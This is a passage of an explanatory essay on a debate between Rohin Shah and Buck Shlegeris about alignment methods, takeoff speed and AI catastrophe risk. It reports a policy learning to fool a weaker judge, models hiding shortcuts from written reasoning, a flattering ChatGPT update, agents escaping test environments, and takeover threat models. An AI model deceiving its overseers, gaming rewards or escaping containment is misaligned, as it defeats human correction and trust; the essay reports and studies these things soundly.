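All three methods rely on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that people can break any task we care about into small subtasks, each of which a person could do in a short time, perhaps a day or only a couple of minutes. Ought, a research organization, was running experiments on it. Shlegeris often gave talks about these proposals to computer scientists, and found them almost always very skeptical that thought could be divided up like this or that the truth would win a debate.

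Shah's first reaction had been the same. Being an effective chief executive does not obviously break down into tasks of a few minutes each. He became more hopeful when he realized that the subtasks need not be direct parts of the job, such as hiring or choosing metrics. The first could be to ask what a chief executive should think about. The tree of questions could also contain the equivalent of millennia of human work, which leaves plenty of room to work out how to think about the job.

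Shlegeris put the chance that the hypothesis basically works out at 30 to 50%. Shah called that perfectly reasonable and said he could imagine thinking about it for a day and arriving at any number from 20 to 80%. Shlegeris recalled that Christiano had given numbers not wildly more optimistic than his own.

Shah himself raised the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a difficulty. When asked how he had solved a hard problem, Ramanujan said he had realized the answer must be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and got it. This does not sound like work one can divide among assistants. Shah thought a large enough tree of assistants might still manage it by trying a great many possibilities, or by discovering which intuitions work and then trusting them.

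Shlegeris objected that "you can't answer a math problem by searching exponentially much". The distilled network has to produce the giant tree's answer without running the tree, using far less computation. This is possible only if the tree was large because it was inefficient. A big enough team could open a safe by trying every combination, for example, but no amount of training on other safes would teach a network to guess the right one. Shah agreed that distillation would fail when a search has no shortcut. But he said that if Ramanujan could find the answer instantly, a shortcut must exist, and whether distillation would find it was an open question.

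Shlegeris wished there were a second Ought, and thought enthusiastic teams of four could make progress on their own.

### Experiments since then

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a striking result on splitting up tasks. An agent that makes a mistake on average once in a million steps has only a 37% chance of completing a million steps without one. The system in this experiment gave each step to a separate call to a language model. According to *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), it took repeated votes on each step until one answer was far enough ahead, and finished without any observed errors. This answers one worry about factored cognition, that small mistakes would pile up in a huge tree. But the task already came as a sequence of steps, so the result doesn't show whether anyone could divide up Ramanujan's problem or a chief executive's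 job.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Shah, provides more evidence about debate. The researchers trained a model on math problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. They knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement. In the ordinary setup, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. In the debate setup, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution. If six of the eight votes favored the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

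Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because when the right answers are unknown, nobody can tell when to stop training before the model gets worse.

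The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

With human judges, debate had a clearer effect on accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single adviser arguing for one answer produced no gain. That is encouraging, though 57.6% is not far above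 a coin flip. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible reason for such differences. They paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on coding and logic problems. Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

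The computer scientists at Shlegeris's talks were therefore partly right. A critic does not guarantee that the true answer wins, but it often makes that more likely, at least where researchers can check the answers.

### Universality

Shah was possibly more excited about universality, the property that the supervisor of an AI system knows everything the system knows. In an example he took from Christiano, an AI that has read a million books is asked to write an original novel but instead stitches together passages from five of them. A supervisor who did not know this would have to read all million books to catch the copying, so supervising the AI would take far more work than running it. A supervisor with universality would know that the AI had copied the passages to look original, and could penalize it.

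Shah did not know whether anyone could build this, but he thought it captured what people actually care about. The one gap he saw was that universality covers what a system knows now, but not how it would behave in situations it has never considered.

Shlegeris was less troubled by this. He reasoned that if a system behaves well only to win trust, that is a fact about its present behavior, so the supervisor would know it. He thought this knowledge would resolve about half of his problem with safety. He would ask the system for the best arguments that it was misaligned, and if he could trust its answer, he would be "pretty okay" with the remaining risk.

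Shah, who remarked that he was now the pessimistic one in a reversal of their roles, still worried about a system that sincerely but wrongly believes it is aligned. He compared it to teenagers who swear undying love and mean it, then fall out of love. An AI might likewise discover, once it could build something enormous in space, that it wanted something humans would not like, and only then begin to deceive them. Shlegeris replied that teenagers had not been selected for swearing accurate oaths, whereas developers could select AI systems for accurate models of themselves. Shah was less sure that developers would coordinate on a subtle problem that did not appear in their existing systems, though he agreed that there might be no problem at all by then.

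Today's models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives supervisors a little of what universality would provide, but training can remove this benefit. If developers penalize a model for the shortcuts it mentions in its reasoning, it may learn to keep taking them without mentioning them.

### Impact regularization

Impact regularization, the last of these methods, lets an AI system pursue whatever goal it has but penalizes it for changing the world too much, so it does not try to align the system. One version, relative reachability, measures the change by which situations the system could still bring about after an action, and another, attainable utility preservation, by how well the system could still achieve a range of other goals.

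Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for carrying a parcel up the stairs and 12 for seizing control of the building's elevators to deliver it faster. After taking the stairs, the robot could do other jobs about as well as if it had stood still. With control of the elevators, it could score 4 points more on each job. Subtracting this change as a penalty leaves 10 points for the stairs and 8 for the elevators, so the robot takes the stairs. The penalty counts gains in what the robot could do as well as losses, because being able to do more gives it more power.

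Shah said that this research had gone quite a bit further than people expected. A system limited in this way could not do something as drastic as stopping every rival AI project, but it might be able to run a company without grabbing resources and power from humans.

Shlegeris was pretty pessimistic because he thought impact was too fuzzy a concept to build an agent around, and that any definition would either leave the AI a loophole or make it useless. The existing methods also assumed that developers could edit the AI's goal, but he expected future systems to get their instructions in English and to represent goals internally in ways nobody could access. He suspected that by the time developers had solved that problem, they would no longer need an impact penalty. He suggested having people rate how sketchy the AI's plans were, which he thought was about as good.

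Shah granted that a perfect optimizer could get around the penalty, but he thought that in practice an AI might learn to tell seizing power from normal business because the two were distinct enough. He also admitted that the approach did not address the underlying problem, and wondered whether he was more optimistic than Shlegeris or just said the same thing less strongly.

Alex Turner, who had developed attainable utility preservation, replied in the comments that he broadly shared the pessimism. He had no good explanation of how the method would scale to very advanced AI or help much with inner alignment, or of how to get everyone to use it. He worked on it because it kept producing surprising experimental results and better theory about why agents seek power. He thought the ideal was fairly clear, though there might be no clean way to reach it.

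Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on relative reachability, corrected a claim Shah had made on the podcast, that under the current formalization an agent with perfect beliefs never gains or loses power. Shah withdrew the claim in the comments, since such an agent can still do something irreversible that leaves it with fewer options. He had been thinking of impact as a change in how well you expect to get what you want. By that definition, nothing affects someone who foresees everything, because they are never surprised. Krakovna answered that this follows only if you compare each moment with the one before, and that a penalty on an AI should instead compare what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. By that comparison, if one passenger on a bus steps on your foot and another steals your wallet, the first is responsible only for the foot. Shah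 said she had convinced him to give his objection less weight.

They did not settle what "doing nothing" means. Shah pointed out that if the comparison is with other drivers falling unconscious at the wheel, then everyone who drives normally has a huge impact on you. Krakovna suggested comparing with drivers who never leave the garage. Shah replied that the roads would then always be empty, so ordinary traffic would count as an impact because it keeps you from driving at 120 miles an hour. Krakovna thought it was an open question whether any baseline could meet every reasonable criterion.

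## Takeoff, incentives and the probability of catastrophe

The first attempts to align a powerful AI system will probably have faults, whichever method people use. Whether anyone can fix them in time depends partly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from little influence on the world to overwhelming influence. Shah said the speed of takeoff was probably the most important contested question in AI alignment.

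### How suddenly AI might arrive

Shah explained the dispute with imaginary units. In a gradual takeoff, AI might improve by one unit in the first year, then by two, three and five in the years after. In a fast takeoff, it improves by one unit, then two, then 20 or 100, far more than anyone would have predicted from the trend.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, had argued that takeoff would be slow, and Shlegeris loved his definition of the term. It requires world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The full version, which AI Impacts quotes, also puts an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. (Shlegeris quoted the main part correctly on the podcast, then misspoke and said output would grow by a factor of four.)

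An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. Shlegeris put the current doubling time at around 20 years, or about 3.5% a year, so even a slow takeoff includes years of growth more than five times as fast as today's. Shah avoided the word "slow" for this reason. Shlegeris summarized this as "things are insane before you have the human-level AI". He thought even AI no smarter than an octopus might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. At 18 he had pictured a few people solving alignment in a laboratory while everyone else ignored them, but he no longer expected that.

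The main argument for a gradual takeoff is that when many people are trying to do something, someone does it fairly well before anyone does it very well. Perry asked whether an AI that could improve itself would break this pattern. Shlegeris answered that a system fairly good at improving itself should come before one very good at it. Shah added that humans already improve themselves, for example with productivity techniques, and that a curve can get extremely steep without a jump.

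Shlegeris also tried to argue the other side, that takeoff could be fast. This would probably require a new approach to overtake deep learning. He could imagine one emerging because the number of very smart young people who had always wanted to be AI researchers had perhaps grown tenfold in ten years. He also thought a field could miss an available idea for a long time, and gave the example of relativity, which he believed somebody could have invented 50 years earlier. Shah replied that the new approach would also have to reach human level before researchers had used up its easy improvements. Shlegeris agreed that this was an "insane sounding claim" but still found it plausible.

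Shlegeris put 70% on a gradual takeoff and said he might change his mind after another hour's thought. Shah said 95% if AGI came within a couple of decades, 80% if it took three to five, and 65 or 70% if it took centuries, because a longer wait leaves more time for a change of approach. When Shlegeris was surprised that Shah's estimate fell so low, Shah said 80% might be right even for the distant case. These figures didn't take other people's opinions into account. Shah expected that talking to someone from MIRI for five hours would make him think a fast takeoff more likely.

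Shah's median date for AGI was 2050, and Shlegeris's was around 2040. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019, Shah had guessed, with great uncertainty, that there was a 50% chance of AGI within two decades. His median had therefore moved by about ten years in eight months.

The economy has not yet sped up in the way Christiano described. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025, Shah said he was reluctant to bet against the trend of roughly 3% growth a year. But by late 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Progress in AI has still looked gradual so far. Shah's team and the research group Epoch combined many benchmarks into one scale, and the scores of models released since 2020 have risen roughly in a straight line.

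But steady progress in AI no longer guarantees a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. A four-year doubling that began in January 2027 would last until the end of 2030. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. If he is right and growth explodes soon afterward, output could double in one year before a four-year doubling could finish. People would then have had little of the warning that both men expected from an economy already in upheaval, even though AI had improved without a jump.

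Shah expects more time than that, perhaps a decade before AI can automate AI research. He compares an AI that is only superb at writing code to a microscope, because it speeds up research, as many earlier tools did, without making growth explode. He thinks an explosion requires AI to supply the ideas as well, and the first systems that can do so may cost more than human researchers. The forecasting group AI Futures tracks the coding milestone that Shah discounts, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI coding. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Shlegeris has said that his own view of how long the later step from early AGI to superintelligence will take is close to the group's model.

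### Would anyone pay for alignment?

A gradual takeoff gives people time to notice problems, but Shlegeris doubted that people would fix them. He imagined companies selling advice from large language models, for instance on city planning. The advice would have to sound good to sell, but a company that insisted on also making it good in ways the city couldn't check would have a less competitive product. He feared that the most popular services would therefore stay somewhat misaligned, that there would always be a bigger problem to deal with, and that the world would eventually be locked in to systems that nobody had properly aligned.

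Shah "totally" believed that this would happen at first, but he expected investment in alignment to grow as AI took on more important work. Engineers often leave a known flaw alone because fixing it isn't worth their time, and he thought they would fix such flaws when doing so became worthwhile. Users would learn from warning shots, which are visible, survivable failures. His example was an AI cashier that starts giving away meals to maximize its tips. It passes the company's internal checks, the problem appears only after release, and everyone demands a better cashier. He also expected regulation and some coordination between companies. When a reader later asked what else made him optimistic, he added that companies will sell AI assistants long before they can build a superintelligence, and that an assistant has to do what its user wants.

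Shlegeris thought neither engineers nor users would be enough. Engineers who built only aligned products would be outsold unless customers could tell the difference. He could think of few cases where businesses sold products of varying danger and customers picked the safe ones.

Most of their analogies support weaker conclusions than either man wanted. Shlegeris said he gave almost every Uber driver five stars, though some were clearly more pleasant than others. He thought the service would be noticeably better for him if good drivers earned 30% more than poor ones, but Uber did not seem to try very hard. He admitted that an Uber executive might call this a stupid idea, since riders care about price. A company's tolerance of a small flaw is weak evidence of how it would respond to a dangerous one.

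Shah's best example of safety was aircraft, and he again gave "planes don't crash" as one reason for optimism in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*. Shlegeris objected that planes are safe everywhere partly because two large manufacturers make most of them and do the expensive design work only once. He thought countries could make enormous amounts of money by refusing to regulate AI, but not by allowing unsafe planes. Another difference is that everyone hears about a plane crash and investigators can usually find the cause, while bad advice from an AI on city planning may take decades to do its damage, and even then people may blame something else.

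Shah said the world had handled biosecurity reasonably well. Shlegeris replied that if it handled AI only that well, "there's no way we're okay". Few people want to kill everyone with a virus, so sloppy rules may be enough for biosecurity. Shlegeris guessed that 99% of synthetic biologists would agree it would be bad if everyone died, but that far fewer than half would agree that doing very dangerous research is bad. Both men wanted to bet on this.

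Shah later wrote in the comments that he had not explained himself well. He did not think the world was doing as well on biosecurity as it should, but he was impressed that decades of research on dangerous pathogens had caused no catastrophic accident. The worst accident he knew of was the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, which killed about 100 people. He allowed that these pathogens might never have been able to cause a catastrophe, since anthrax hardly spreads between people, in which case the lack of a catastrophic accident would show little. He also said that he would change his views significantly if COVID-19, whose origin is still in dispute, turned out to have come from a laboratory.

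He considered nuclear weapons a better case, because they certainly could have caused a catastrophe. Shlegeris pointed to Daniel Ellsberg's account of the United States secretly threatening first strikes. Shah gave more weight to the fact that nuclear war "just never happened". He argued that surviving several real close calls a year for decades would be an absurd coincidence, so the calls cannot have been as close as people think. This argument is fair but has limits. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of 70 years without a nuclear war would be less than one in a thousand. At 2% a year, it would be about one in four. The record is therefore strong evidence against the most alarming estimates, but it is compatible with a level of risk that nobody should accept from AI.

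Shah's last example was Waymo, which had been slower than its rivals to put self-driving cars on the road. He believed this was mostly out of concern for safety. Shlegeris found the example "interesting and slightly persuasive", and later events have supported it. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business a year later. In this case too, the harm was visible and a regulator could stop the company.

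Shlegeris and Shah disagreed partly about how many companies would be building advanced AI. Shlegeris pictured firms releasing a better system every year. If the leader held back its new system, the next three would each move up a place. Shah pictured more than 100 companies, with 10 or 20 clear front-runners, and still thought they could agree to hold back, on their own or under international rules. He had told AI Impacts in 2019 that a race to build AI differs from a nuclear standoff because an AI catastrophe also destroys whoever causes it. Going a little faster gives a country or company a little more power but raises the chance of extinction, which is a bad trade for everyone. Racers would hold back for this reason only if they believed in the danger.

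Later events have given each of them some support. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The company explained that it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who tried the update before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt it was slightly off. This is very close to what Shlegeris had feared. But users complained in public and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, as Shah would have predicted. The flattery was crude, though, and OpenAI might have kept a milder version.

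In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents fit what Shah meant by a warning shot much better than flattery does, and companies and officials responded by trying to change how developers build and test AI. It is unclear whether these changes will be enough. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that September, he wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

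Promises by companies have proved a weak form of coordination. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing dangerous capabilities, made strong commitments, but the third mostly dropped the word "commitment". Shah told 80,000 Hours that he approved of flexibility, because ideas about what is safe keep changing. For example, researchers used to want more writing about alignment in a model's training data, and many now want to filter it out so that a misaligned model knows less about the safeguards against it. But he also said that companies can abandon such promises. He would rather have expert outside auditors supervise them, as central banks supervise commercial banks, though he was unsure whether this was possible in the current political climate.

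His account of working at Google DeepMind also sounds much like Shlegeris's old worry. A new model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. He said the company does care but can do only a few things for safety at a time, so outsiders might do best to think of it as "apathetic". His team can advise against a launch but cannot veto it.

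### Five percent and fifty percent

When Perry asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, Shah said 5% and Shlegeris said 50%.

Shah's figure assumed that longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future, would keep working on the problem, although he first called it "unconditional on anything". Without them, his figure was 10%, which he had partly carried over from his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. That estimate covered only AI systems that pursue their own goals against humans, and it ignored the opinions of other researchers. In 2019 he also said he would be surprised if AI caused extinction by deceiving people before anyone had caught an earlier system deceiving people.

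Shah then remembered that his estimate also assumed a gradual takeoff. Perry asked whether it would rise to 10% in a fast one, and he said yes. This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 interview, in which he put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though he trusted that number less than his others. If the risk is 5% in a gradual takeoff and 70% in a fast one, a 95% chance of a gradual takeoff gives a total risk of about 8%, and an 80% chance gives 18%.

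Shlegeris had changed his mind about much of what went into his own estimate but had not recalculated it, and said that maybe he was "being really dumb". Compared with Shah, he thought that a fast takeoff was more likely, that alignment might be harder, and that people were worse at coordinating. Shah put the chance that the first thing anyone tries will just work at perhaps 30%, while Shlegeris was almost sure that there was a real problem.

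Shlegeris was no more pessimistic than Shah about the technical work. He gave a 30% chance that good competitive alignment techniques, including ones for inner alignment, would exist by the time they mattered. A competitive technique adds so little expense and sacrifices so little capability that developers have no reason to skip it. Shah first said that 30% might be his own median, then decided that it seemed a bit high.

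Suppose that both men accept 30% and that such a technique always prevents catastrophe. Shlegeris's 50% must then come entirely from the other 70% of cases, so his risk in those cases is about 71%. Shah's 5% implies a risk of about 7% in the same cases. The tenfold gap therefore comes entirely from the cases without such a technique. Shlegeris reached much the same conclusion on the podcast, saying that takeoff speed was not an enormous crux for him because, without competitive techniques, he expected a very high probability of doom even in a gradual takeoff. The main disagreement was perhaps about coordination and incentives.

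Shah also saw a chance to test safety techniques on weaker systems. Shlegeris doubted that this would help enough. Some problems might appear in an AI as capable as a human but not in one as capable as a dog, and methods for corralling dogs don't work on people. Shah replied that an AI with a dog's abilities might already be an existential risk, since it could learn to do many other things. He thought the cashier's problem with motivation would probably appear even earlier, and he did not know what new problems to expect after that.

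Neither man has adopted the other's view. In 2026 Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. This is not necessarily more optimistic than his earlier estimate of 50%, which had no deadline. He also mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Together, these figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction.

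Shah gave no percentage for the risk of catastrophic misalignment in his latest interview. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarized him as considering it "plausible but unlikely". Shah said the arguments he had seen show that it could happen, not that it will happen by default. He thinks developers may well train a model to deceive them, but if they train it on tasks that last a week, he expects it to learn to cheat for a good score at the end of the week. A plan to take over the world needs much longer-term goals. Many reported cases of scheming look to him like a model playing an evil AI from science fiction, or like one defending values that are arguably good. The good behavior of current models doesn't reassure him much, because people can still follow what they are doing, and his original worry was about systems that people can't follow. He also worries that AI will speed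 up technical safety research but not governance.

Christiano, whose essay had persuaded Shah that a gradual takeoff was more likely, has become much more worried. In 2019 he estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.
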